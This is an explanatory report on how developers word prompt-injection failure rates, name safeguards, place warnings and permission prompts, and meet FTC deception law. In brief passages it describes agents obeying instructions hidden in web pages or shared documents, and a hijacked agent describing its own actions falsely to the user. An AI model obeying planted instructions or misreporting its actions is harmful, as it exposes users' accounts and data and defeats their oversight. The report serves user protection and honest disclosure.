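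Developers also have to choose how to present numbers. Each statement in the table below is true of Opus 4.8's browser test, in which attackers made 1,290 attempts with the safeguards on.

| Wording | Most useful for deciding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "98% fewer attacks succeeded" | Whether to turn the safeguards on | Conceals how many still succeed |
| "0.5% of attacks succeeded, down from 31.5%" | Whether to turn them on, and what to let the agent reach | Gives no idea of the size of the test |
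| "99.5% of attacks failed" | Whether the safeguards work at all | Leaves the reader to work out the failures |
| "1 attack in 200 succeeded" | How seriously to take this one risk | Awkward to compare with another "1 in" figure |
| "5 in 1,000 attacks succeeded, compared with 315 in 1,000 without safeguards" | Which setting or product to choose | Suggests a test of exactly 1,000 |
| "6 or 7 of 1,290 attempts succeeded" | How much evidence there is | Hard to compare with tests of other sizes |

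The relative reduction makes a safeguard look most effective. It is the fall in the rate divided by the original rate, so a fall from 31.5% to 0.5% is a reduction of (31.5 − 0.5) ÷ 31.5 = 98.4%. A fall from 50% to 1% is also a 98% reduction, but a customer who sees only that percentage can't tell that it leaves twice as much risk.

Relative reductions still help firms decide whether safeguards are worth having. Suppose a small firm expects 40 attacks a year and a large one 400, each like a single attempt in the test. Without safeguards, the small firm should expect about 13 successful attacks and the large one 126. With safeguards, the figures fall to 0.2 and 2, a 98% reduction for both. But to decide whether the agent may open the payroll, each firm needs the number of attacks that still succeed, and two a year may be too many.

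Whether to report successes or failures also depends on what the reader is deciding. GPT-5.5's robustness score of 0.963 suits a reader who wants to know whether the defence generally works, but someone choosing precautions needs the failure rate of 3.7%. If a successful attack would cost $20,000, each attack has an expected loss of $740 at that rate, compared with $40 at the previous model's 0.2%. Developers can avoid favouring either by giving both: "For every 1,000 attacks in our test, the model resisted 963 and obeyed 37."

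"One in" figures are easy to picture on their own but hard to compare, because a larger number means a smaller risk. A hurried reader could easily think that 1 in 270 is worse than 1 in 27. The order is obvious when both risks have the same denominator, as in 370 and about 3,700 users per 100,000. The denominator has to be large enough for the smallest risk in the comparison. For example, a risk of 1 in 27,000 is about 0.04 per thousand users, which few people can picture.

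Counts help most when a reader has to combine several rates. Suppose that one browser session in 10,000 contains an attack, and that a classifier flags 90% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless sessions. Only about one warning in twelve is real, but many users would conclude from these percentages that nearly all are. Out of 100,000 sessions, ten contain an attack, and the classifier flags nine of them. It also flags about 100 of the 99,990 harmless sessions, so nine of roughly 109 warnings are real. Psychologists call counts of this kind natural frequencies. A user who finds that most warnings are false alarms has therefore understood the product correctly, and checking each one is still sensible if the possible loss is large.

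Ulmer and colleagues explain that listeners treat round numbers as approximate and other numbers as exact. "31.5%" and "0.963" therefore imply a precision that a test on a few hundred or thousand attacks may not have. In a consumer notice, it is more honest to write "about 5 in 1,000" than "0.5%" alone, and the exact count can go in the system card.

In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues examined, most people preferred to receive numbers, alone or with words. People who prefer numbers may still misunderstand them, and the same researchers point out that people with less mathematical skill may be less comfortable with numbers. That is a reason to keep the word and add the number, so that readers can use whichever they prefer.

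### Experiments with AI chatbots

Researchers have begun to test similar wording on AI users, but the experiments cover uncertainty about a chatbot's answer rather than the failure rate of a safeguard.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study, by a group that included several researchers at Meta. In June 2025 they showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Most versions included some sign of how reliable it was: a label reading high or low confidence, a figure of "85%" or "30%", or icons for sources, with or without a sentence such as "Plant experts agree". A control group saw the answer alone.

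The signs made little difference. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high confidence at 3.77 and those marked low confidence at 3.62. Labels produced slightly more trust than percentages. After participants learned whether the answer was right, its correctness had a very large effect on their trust, and the type of sign no longer had any. Each person judged one screenshot and had nothing at stake, so the experiment can't show what people would learn from seeing such labels every day.

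Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people changed their interpretation during the interview. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each interpretation is, but they show that "85%" is ambiguous even to regular users. "Blocks 99.5%" is at least as ambiguous, because it could mean 99.5% of attacks, of attempts, of users, or of the time.

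More detail doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 American graduates eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer that was wrong half the time. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. A quarter of them saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each doubtful word.

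People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty (73% against 67%). People who saw the diagram followed links less often (32% against 56%) and made fewer web searches (25% against 34%). Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people may have found the diagram clear enough to judge reliability without outside sources. If so, the diagram made people feel they had checked the answer without making them more accurate.

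The wording of a hedge can also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. That experiment tested a chatbot's hedges about its own answers. It is still unclear whether a developer's statement that "we know that some attacks get through" works better than "some attacks may get through", but this would be easy to test.

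Developers should be wary of letting the model describe its own protection. Eikema and colleagues tested three small open models and scored how well the confidence of each model's wording matched the consistency of its answers. Before special training, the models scored 0.52 or 0.53, where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Training raised the best score to 0.79. Today's leading models may do better, but a user who asks an agent whether it is safe to open an email should still get the developer's tested statement rather than a hedge the model improvises.

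Some of these findings probably apply to safeguards. People will supply their own meaning for a percentage unless the developer gives one, and they may rely on a detailed display instead of taking the precautions it was supposed to encourage. The findings about checking apply less well. Users can look up a medical answer they doubt, but they can't look up whether a web page contains a hidden instruction that the classifier missed. An answer's confidence score also changes with each question, whereas a safeguard's failure rate describes a whole set of tests. Participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment learned at once when an answer was wrong. The victim of a prompt injection may not find out for weeks, so users learn much more slowly from experience that their trust was misplaced.

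### Whether frank limits drive people away

Experiments with chatbots offer some reassurance to developers who fear that publishing a failure rate will scare customers away. Marking an answer with low confidence instead of high lowered its perceived accuracy by only 0.15 points out of five, and trust in chatbots that showed confidence or sources often did not differ from trust in one that showed neither.

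Overconfidence seems to lose more trust later. When Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer had been right, average trust fell by 0.57 points among those who had seen a high-confidence sign and 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. Ulmer and colleagues report the same tendency in research on human speakers, where confident people are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in people who hedge is more resilient. AI safeguards do fail, and the press reports the failures. When that happens, a company that advertised "protection against prompt injection" will have more to explain than one that said 5 in 1,000 attacks got through.

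Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019), in *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals may be more likely*, found that people perceive wide ranges as less certain, even though they are more likely to contain the true value. A developer that honestly reports "between 0% and 2.3%" may therefore look less sure of itself than a competitor that reports "0%" from the same test. The best response is to run a larger test, which narrows the range, and to explain in the meantime that the width comes from the number of scenarios tested.

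Vague wording can also frighten people more than a figure would. If readers take "rarely" to mean 10%, replacing it with "about 5 in 1,000" should reassure most of them. Companies with effective safeguards have the most to gain from giving figures, and those that lose customers will tend to be the ones with high residual risk.

Developers should also consider what people would give up after reading about a risk. A parent who learns that a content filter misses some material has no reason to switch it off, since it still blocks the rest. A finance director who learns that 8.5% of scenarios end in a successful attack may keep the agent away from the company's bank account, and the developer should count that as a success. Disclosure does harm when someone stops using an agent for low-risk tasks because of a figure that matters only for high-risk ones. Stating which tasks the figure applies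 to would do more to prevent this than leaving the figure out.

None of these experiments tracked whether people kept using a protected product, so the size of the effect on sales or use is unknown. Still, the evidence is good enough that companies that want to stay vague should have to justify it.

### Wording rules

In the table below, "strong" means consistent results across many samples in more than one field, "moderate" means support from one substantial set of experiments, and "weak" means support from a small or indirect study. Rules marked "arithmetic" follow from the calculations above. None of the ratings is based on a test of AI safeguards.

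| Rule | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Give a number with every probability word | "Attacks rarely succeeded (about 5 in 1,000 attempts)" | Strong |
| Put the number in the sentence, not in a separate key | No "low risk" with a link to definitions | Moderate |
| Write "a small chance that", not "unlikely that" | "There is a small chance that an attack will succeed" | Moderate for climate, untested elsewhere |
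| Name exactly what the percentage counts | "0.5% of attack attempts led the agent to obey", not "0.5% risk" | Weak |
| Give both rates, not only the reduction | "0.5%, down from 31.5%", not "98% fewer" | Arithmetic |
| Give the failures as well as the successes | "Resisted 963 of every 1,000 and obeyed 37" | Arithmetic |
| Use one denominator for all the risks being compared | "370 and 3,700 in 100,000", not "1 in 270 and 1 in 27" | Arithmetic |
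| Put a precaution next to any detailed display of risk | "Check the recipient before you approve an email" | Weak |
| State the limit even if it may put some people off | "Some attacks still get through" | Weak, but from both chatbots and human speakers |

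## Naming the feature and placing the warning

Many users will never open a system card, but they see a safeguard's name whenever they look at the settings. If the switch reads "Safe mode", that name can undercut a carefully worded failure rate on another page. Carmakers have had this problem for years, and researchers have measured how much a name can change what people expect.

### What a name leads people to expect

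Tesla's Autopilot and Cadillac's Super Cruise both keep a car in its lane and control its speed, but the driver still has to watch the road. Engineers call this Level 2 automation. In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone about five such systems. Each driver answered questions about two of the five names, chosen at random (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). The interviewers didn't mention the brands or describe the systems.

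IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of drivers asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No other name exceeded 33%. Six per cent thought they could safely nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other systems. California's regulators later challenged the name Autopilot as misleading. The lowest hands-off figure in Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests* is 21%, for Traffic Jam Assist, even though that name indicates where the system works and that it only helps.

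A name can also make drivers trust a feature too little. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that allowed hands-free driving, but only 27% of drivers thought this was safe (Autoblog, 2019). The survey therefore showed signs of over-reliance on Autopilot and under-reliance on Super Cruise. Some drivers probably recognised Autopilot as Tesla's, so Tesla's reputation may partly explain the Autopilot result. Teoh found much less variation among the other four names, which suggests that avoiding an extreme name matters more than finding a perfect one.

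In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) trained 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system, then had them drive about 31 miles in a Cadillac with its logos covered. Half learned about the system as "AutonoDrive", from materials that emphasised what it could do. The other half learned about it as "DriveAssist", from materials that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both groups used the same system, and both sets of materials contained the same basic safety information.

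All but two of the 90 drivers correctly answered that they had to keep paying attention. But the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid a collision in all eight situations the researchers described, and more willing to eat or hold a phone while driving. Many believed that the system would respond to cars beside them, although all the training materials said that it would not. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which funded the study, reports in a fact sheet of the same title that the AutonoDrive group kept their hands off the wheel for more of the drive and were more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond when the system unexpectedly handed back control.

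Singer and Jenness changed the name and the emphasis together, so their experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the name alone. But companies usually choose a name and marketing that give the same impression, so the combined effect is what matters in practice. The drivers' answers also show that people can know the general rule and still be wrong about particular limits. If a developer asks users whether they know that AI can make mistakes, they will probably say yes, but the developer will learn little about what they would let an agent do.

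Overselling a safety feature can reduce trust in it later. Singer and Jenness describe a simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, in which 51 people read about a cruise control system and used it three times over six weeks. Participants whose description omitted the system's problems trusted it at first but ended with the lowest trust of any group. Drivers discover such problems by seeing the car make mistakes. Failures of an AI safeguard are harder to see, so trust based on an inflated name may last until the first serious loss.

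These results suggest that "Safe mode" and "Protected browsing" are poor names for AI safeguards. Neither identifies the danger, so people will supply their own idea of safety. A parent might take "Teen-safe" to cover sexual content, self-harm, strangers and bad homework answers, even though the developer built it for only the first two. "Teen content filter" implies less protection and describes the mechanism. For a browser agent, "hidden-instruction filter" is clumsy but accurate, and most people know that filters let some things through.

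Names that emphasise convenience can also mislead. Anthropic's Auto Mode is the pair of safeguards behind Opus 5's clean browser test, but a cautious user could easily assume that "Auto" means less supervision and turn the protection off.

### What private browsing notices got wrong

Web browsers offer a private mode that deletes a session's history and cookies from the user's device but doesn't hide the user from websites, employers or internet providers. Like a safeguard against prompt injection, private mode protects against one danger, works where users can't see it and has a name that suggests much broader protection.

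Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Your Secrets Are Safe*, tested whether browsers' notices corrected people's false beliefs about private mode. They showed each of 460 people one of 13 notices, presented as coming from an imaginary browser called Onyx. Twelve used real text from Chrome, Firefox, Safari and other browsers. The thirteenth was deliberately vague, saying that private mode "protects your privacy and keeps you safe". Participants then predicted what would happen in 20 situations, 14 of which had the same correct answer in every browser.

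People who saw the vague notice answered 10.4 of the 14 correctly on average. Only two notices produced significantly higher scores, both from Chrome's desktop version, with averages of 11.1 and 11.3. Across all the notices, 56% of participants believed Google couldn't save their searches in private mode even when they were logged in to a Google account. Forty per cent thought websites couldn't estimate their location, and 27% thought the mode gave extra protection against viruses. The participants had a notice in front of them and had been told to read it, so ordinary users would probably do worse.

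Wu and colleagues suggest that Chrome did better because its notices addressed mistakes that users were likely to make. One said that activity "might still be visible to" websites, employers or schools, and internet providers. The total scores support this explanation only weakly, because Safari's mobile notice listed no gaps in protection and its estimated benefit was almost as large. The answers about particular observers are more convincing. The table compares how many people wrongly believed that private mode would stop tracking by an employer or an internet provider.

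| Notice | What it said about who could still see | Wrong about employers | Wrong about internet providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave, desktop | Named the employer, the provider and the sites visited | 13.5% | 5.4% |
| Brave, mobile | Nothing | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Firefox, desktop | Named the employer and the provider | 17.1% | 5.9% |
| Firefox, mobile | Nothing, but promised "tracking protection" | 45.7% | 37.1% |

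About 35 people saw each notice, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are large and appear in both browsers. Firefox's desktop notice also seems to have corrected a belief it didn't mention. Only 8.6% of its readers thought the government couldn't track them, compared with 42.9% for the mobile version. Readers apparently applied what the notice said about one outside observer to another. Beliefs about viruses and location varied little between notices, so readers didn't extend the warning to different dangers.

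Firefox's desktop and phone notices both offered "tracking protection", but only the desktop notice explained who could still see users' activity. Many phone users thought the protection applied to far more than the advertising trackers it was meant to cover. "Prompt injection protection" could mislead in the same way, because people who have never heard of prompt injection may remember only the word "protection".

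Stating a limit can also create new misunderstandings. Brave and Firefox correctly told people that the browser would keep downloaded files. But 62% of people who read Brave's notice and 77% of those who read Firefox's wrongly thought the browser would also keep a list of those files, compared with 32% of people who saw the vague notice. Similarly, a developer that writes "the agent may still see your passwords" might lead users to think the agent stores them. Firefox's notice also made people significantly more confident without making them significantly more accurate overall, so users' confidence that they understood a notice is poor evidence that it worked.

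In *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode* (2018), 17 of 25 participants said that a notice should mention every type of attacker that could defeat the protection. Participants also wanted to know what private mode protected them from, but the notices mostly described how it worked, such as by deleting cookies. AI developers make the same mistake when they announce adversarial training and layered classifiers. A more useful notice would be "This filter looks for instructions hidden in web pages. It misses some, and it does not check files you upload," provided that this is true of the product.

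### General disclaimers

The most common warning on AI products is some version of "can make mistakes". In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, students saw advice, attributed to ChatGPT, in favor of the other. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

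The title is a little too strong for this result. The students gave the advice about half the weight that people usually give an adviser in such experiments, so there was little trust for the warning to reduce. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Because both diagnoses were plausible, it measured how often students followed the AI rather than whether they followed it when they should.

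In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 people to answer two logic questions from the American law school entrance test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, received good or bad advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem.

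On the logic questions, people without the reminder adopted good advice 66% of the time and bad advice 56% of the time. With the reminder, they adopted good advice 71% of the time and bad advice 44%. Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing the rate for good advice by the rate for bad advice, and this ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62. Two treatments that were more elaborate, highlighting uncertain words and leaving the reader to work out the suggested answer, made people more resistant to bad advice but also tended to make them less likely to adopt good advice.

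The reminder did not significantly improve the ratio when people estimated the contents of jars. The improvement on the logic questions is encouraging but needs repeating, because Bo and colleagues made many comparisons and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 25. If it holds, one reason may be that "remember to verify", unlike "can make mistakes", is an instruction, which participants could follow by thinking about the question again.

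*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed these and other experiments and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. More specific information seemed to work better. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect errors and rely on the system appropriately across three kinds of task. By contrast, Spearing and colleagues made people more sceptical of AI in general without significantly reducing the influence of particular false claims. Those people resembled the AutonoDrive drivers, who knew they had to pay attention but misjudged what the car could detect.

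### Why people discount warnings

People stop noticing a warning that appears every time and is seldom followed by anything bad. Psychologists call this habituation. Each time users dismiss a warning without harm, they learn to dismiss the next one faster. This can happen even with a good detector, such as the classifier in the earlier example, whose warnings were mostly false alarms.

Bo and colleagues suspected that their reminder would lose its effect in this way, but they couldn't test this because each participant saw only four pieces of advice. They suggest showing disclaimers only when errors are especially likely, or working them into the conversation so that they are less predictable. Wu and colleagues cite security researchers who have tried warnings that change their appearance. A new colour may regain people's attention for a while, but if the warning is still usually irrelevant,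 they have good reason to keep ignoring it.

Admitting a weakness can also raise trust, because it makes a company look honest and people may extend that impression to the product. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) claims to have found both this effect and habituation, but the evidence is weak. In this exploratory survey, 52 mostly well-educated people gave 378 sets of ratings to short passages about finance, medicine and AI. Each passage had no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end or a banner at the top.

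Placement had no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer influenced them. Average scores ranged from 3.12 out of 5 with no disclaimer to 3.40 with a bold one. People can't be influenced by a disclaimer they never saw, so a score of 3.12 suggests that many participants misunderstood the question or answered carelessly. Todkar bases the claim that people ignore banners on nearly identical scores for AI passages with a banner (3.11) and those without any disclaimer (3.12).

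The evidence that candour raises trust comes from written comments, including one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits. This reaction is plausible, and developers should look for it in their own tests, but a few comments can't show how common it is. The added trust can help if it leads readers to follow the company's advice, such as keeping the agent out of the payroll. It does harm when readers take the admission as proof that the company has the problem under control. Developers can tell these responses apart by checking which accounts people connect after reading the warning, rather than asking how much they trust the product.

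### Choosing the moment to warn

Every user sees a notice at sign-up, but only once, and when they are least able to understand it. Singer and Jenness describe a study in which 15 drivers learned about a cruise control system and then used it ten times over two months. The drivers tended to forget the limits they had learned about in training but never encountered on the road. Users of an email agent may never notice a prompt injection, so they will probably forget a warning about it too. Sign-up is a better time to ask for a lasting decision, such as which accounts the agent may open, because the setting stays in place after the user forgets the reason for it.

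Onboarding can even increase over-reliance. Singer and Jenness gave drivers a booklet, a video or a live demonstration on the road. Drivers rated the demonstration the most useful, but those who had seen it were the least likely to respond promptly when the system handed back control. A smooth demonstration of an AI agent may have the same effect. A developer could include one staged failure, for example by showing the agent following an instruction hidden in a shared document, so that users see what the warning describes.

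A standing footer shows the same warning whether the agent is summarising a recipe or paying an invoice. Status icons can be missed or misunderstood. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos of a Mercedes dashboard and asked what the driving system was doing. Most untrained volunteers struggled to tell when it had stopped steering. Many of those with training noticed, but often couldn't explain why it had stopped. Many users would probably not notice if a small shield icon disappeared when a safeguard was off, so the agent should stop and tell them in words.

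A permission prompt appears at the best moment, just before the agent sends, buys or deletes something. Its weakness is that nearly every request is harmless. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one browser session in 10,000 contains an injection and that 0.5% of injections succeed. If the agent asks for approval once per session, only one request in two million comes from a hijacked agent, so someone who approves everything without reading will almost never regret it. Without the safeguards, 31.5% of injections would succeed, and about one request in 32,000 would come from a hijacked agent. A better classifier therefore makes users safer but gives them less reason to read the prompts.

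Users may also fail to catch a manipulated agent when they are paying attention. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which 77 people used an AI model to solve quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. The researchers had planted plausible false information in the model's answers. The people who relied on the model most copied whole paragraphs, didn't try to understand the task and accepted false information even after hesitating over it. The experiment suggests that doubt is often not enough to make someone refuse, although it didn't involve permission prompts, which give people a clearer chance to stop.

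The content of the prompt probably matters as much as its timing. In OpenAI's demonstration, the Atlas agent was about to resign on the user's behalf. Almost anyone would have noticed the mistake if a prompt had read "Send your resignation to the chief executive?", but few would notice a changed account number on a familiar supplier's invoice. A prompt that reads only "Allow the agent to continue?" would reveal neither problem. Developers should show the recipient, the amount and any attachment, and take these details from the action itself instead of asking the agent to describe it, because a hijacked agent may describe it falsely. They should also mark anything unusual, such as a recipient the user has never written to.

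To keep prompts rare enough to be read, developers can reserve them for actions that have serious consequences or are hard to undo. They can also decide what happens if nobody responds, but they should never treat silence as approval. In the Cadillac that Singer and Jenness used, an inattentive driver gets a flashing light, then a red light with a beep or vibration, then a spoken order to take control. If the driver still does nothing, the car stops, turns on its hazard lights and contacts emergency services. An agent has an easier safe option, which is to leave the email unsent.

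### Instructions that people can follow

A warning should give people something to do, but some instructions are impossible to follow. Users must be able to recognise when an instruction applies and carry it out using what the product shows them. The effort must also be small enough that the product is still worth using.

| Instruction | What it requires | Can most users do it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Use logged-out mode for shopping sites" | Choosing a setting before the task | Yes. The agent can compare prices without access to the account, and the user completes the purchase |
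| "Do not connect the agent to your payroll" | Leaving one account unconnected | Yes, and it limits the damage even if every other safeguard fails |
| "Check the recipient before you approve an email" | Reading one line at the right moment | Usually, if prompts are rare and show the real address |
| "Avoid pages with malicious instructions" | Recognising text that may be invisible | No |
| "Monitor the agent closely" | Watching every step for as long as it runs | Seldom, and it removes most of the benefit |

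Most workable instructions require one decision in advance, whereas monitoring requires continuous attention to something that almost always goes well. Drivers of partially automated cars find this hard even though they can see the road and their own lives are at stake. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes a survey of about 600 owners who regularly used these systems, and its title states the result. An office worker is less likely to succeed at monitoring an agent that reads hundreds of pages in another window, sometimes for days.

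Such an instruction may protect the company more than the user. If the agent sends a confidential file to a stranger, the developer can point out that it told the user to monitor the agent. Blanchard and colleagues describe two kinds of legal case that help show where a duty to check is reasonable. Courts have penalised lawyers who filed documents citing cases invented by an AI model. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and has a professional duty to do so. But when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The customer had no particular reason to check one part of the airline's site against another.

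Developers can apply a similar test before they publish a warning by asking a few ordinary users to follow its instruction during a realistic task with an agent set up to misbehave. If most of them miss the misbehavior, the instruction doesn't reduce the risk, and the developer shouldn't count it as a safeguard. Under the medical standard's order of measures, the developer should first look for a design change, such as blocking messages to new recipients until the user adds the address. If none is possible, the developer should say plainly that users can't detect this kind of failure and advise them to keep the agent away from anything they can't risk losing.

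## Checking safety claims against the law

A company that gives a filter a misleading name, or puts its limits where users are unlikely to see them, may be breaking the law. In the United States, the main test comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) reviewed the decided cases and explained when it treats a claim as deceptive. State laws often use much the same test, and several states are now suing OpenAI over its statements about safety.

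### The test for deception

The FTC looks for a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The claim must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The agency doesn't have to show that anyone was actually deceived.

Claims can be express or implied. "Blocks 99% of attacks" is an express claim, and its words establish its meaning. An advertisement that shows a child alone with a chatbot under the heading "teen protections" implies that parents needn't supervise. The FTC can often identify an implied claim from the advertisement as a whole, including which phrases appear next to each other. Otherwise it needs outside evidence of how reasonable consumers understand the advertisement.

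Under the FTC's test, an omission is deceptive when readers need the missing fact to avoid being misled. The FTC also says some omissions are lawful even when the information would have helped consumers, so the test creates no general duty to publish a failure rate. A developer that advertises "protection against prompt injection" may have to qualify that claim. A competitor that sells a similar browser agent without mentioning attacks has made no such claim, but it still faces some legal risk because the FTC treats every sale as an implied promise that the product is fit for its purpose. An agent sold to handle email would break that promise if it regularly forwarded private files to strangers.

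If reasonable people can understand a company's claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. A developer that writes "Blocks 99.5%" therefore has to rule out any likely but false reading of the figure. The FTC disregards misreadings by an "insignificant and unrepresentative" group, and gives the example of people who believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The mistaken beliefs about private browsing described in the last section were too common to dismiss on that ground.

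When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would interpret it. Its examples include children, the elderly and the terminally ill, and it judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. A developer can therefore use "attack success rate" without much explanation in a system card for security teams, but it can't assume that parents will understand the term. If it advertises to teenagers, it has to consider what an ordinary teenager would believe.

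The materiality of claims about safeguards is seldom in doubt. The FTC presumes that express claims are material and also treats claims as material when they significantly involve health or safety. It is more cautious about bringing cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, since a seller who lies about them loses repeat customers. But users have great difficulty noticing when a prompt injection filter fails, so market pressure does little to keep the advertising honest.

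### Net impression and fine print

The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, meaning what a reasonable reader takes from the whole advertisement. It examines "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", to use a phrase the agency quotes. A page can therefore be deceptive even if every sentence on it is true. Suppose a launch page has a picture of a padlock, the name "Protected Browsing", praise from a customer and a footnote with the attack success rate. A lawyer who approves these one at a time may miss the overall message that browsing with the agent is safe.

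Fine print often fails to correct a misleading headline because reasonable people may read only the headline. The FTC recognises that many people don't finish an advertisement, and that a company can draw attention away from the qualifications in its own advertisement. It also warns that standard disclaimers may not be enough. The experiments in the last section give this view some support, since a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how often medical students followed its advice.

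A company that first attracts a customer by deception may have broken the law even if the customer learns the truth before paying. This matters for AI developers because they often put the attractive claim in an announcement and the limits in a help page or system card. A user who signs up because of a claim of "secure browsing" has already relied on that claim by the time the app displays a warning.

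The FTC generally allows companies to leave some details out of a headline if they disclose them clearly and conspicuously. The safest headline is one that would still be true if the reader stopped there. For a feature that misses some hidden instructions, "Catches most hidden instructions" meets that standard if the developer's results support it, but "Stops hidden instructions" doesn't, even with a footnote.

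The FTC generally ignores puffery, meaning obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. But it rejected the puffery defence from a company that had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase gave more weight to other grossly exaggerated claims. A vague phrase like "robust safeguards" may sometimes pass as puffery, but Google's "our most secure model family to date" probably wouldn't, because someone could check the comparison.

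Writing "we believe" offers limited legal protection. The FTC can act against a stated opinion if the company doesn't honestly hold it, misstates its basis, or presents it so that readers reasonably take it as fact. OpenAI explained the testing behind its belief that its public safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which makes that belief easier to defend than an unexplained "we believe our agent is safe".

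### Evidence before the claim

Companies must also have evidence, called substantiation, before they make a factual claim about a product. An advertiser without a reasonable basis for its claim breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true. If it writes "tests show", it must have the kind of tests readers would expect from those words.

The FTC's case against Workado shows how this applies to an accuracy figure. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

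According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company claimed that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. But the developers of the underlying model had trained or tuned it to classify only academic writing, while Workado's users submitted marketing copy. Out of 100 AI-written marketing texts, a detector with 98% accuracy would miss two, and Workado's would miss about 47.

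Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, as Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC's AI crackdown continues* notes. Under the order, Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. The company must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088.

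An AI company could easily repeat Workado's alleged mistake with a prompt injection filter. The business in the earlier example, which builds a browser agent on the API and quotes Anthropic's 0.5% rate, would be making an unsubstantiated claim about its own product.

The FTC wanted Workado's evidence to be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". A clean result in 129 scenarios is too little to support "blocks every attack", a test on the same attacks the developer trained on is poor quality, and a result from the previous model may be out of date. The agency hasn't set a minimum number of scenarios. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standards for AI performance claims are still developing but will probably require information about how the company trained and tested the model.

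The proposed order would also require Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. Developers could adopt this rule voluntarily by linking each safety figure in an announcement to a short account of the test. Marketing teams would then have to find the evidence before publication, and readers could see which product each figure describes.

In 2024, the FTC brought a case against Evolv, which sells AI-powered security scanners, many of them to schools. The agency alleged that Evolv had misled customers by claiming its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings, when they had missed some weapons and set off false alarms over ordinary items. Evolv settled, accepting a ban on unsupported claims and letting certain schools cancel their contracts. AI classifiers make the same two kinds of error, so a developer that promises to "stop misuse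 without getting in your way" needs evidence about both.

### When the name is the claim

California's case against Tesla shows that regulators can treat a product's name as a deceptive claim. In 2022 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla told drivers to stay attentive, but the department argued that this disclaimer contradicted the names and did not stop them from being misleading.

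In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's use of the names was deceptive. Tesla faced a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in California unless it corrected its marketing. It stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there, and in February 2026 the department announced it would not impose the suspension.

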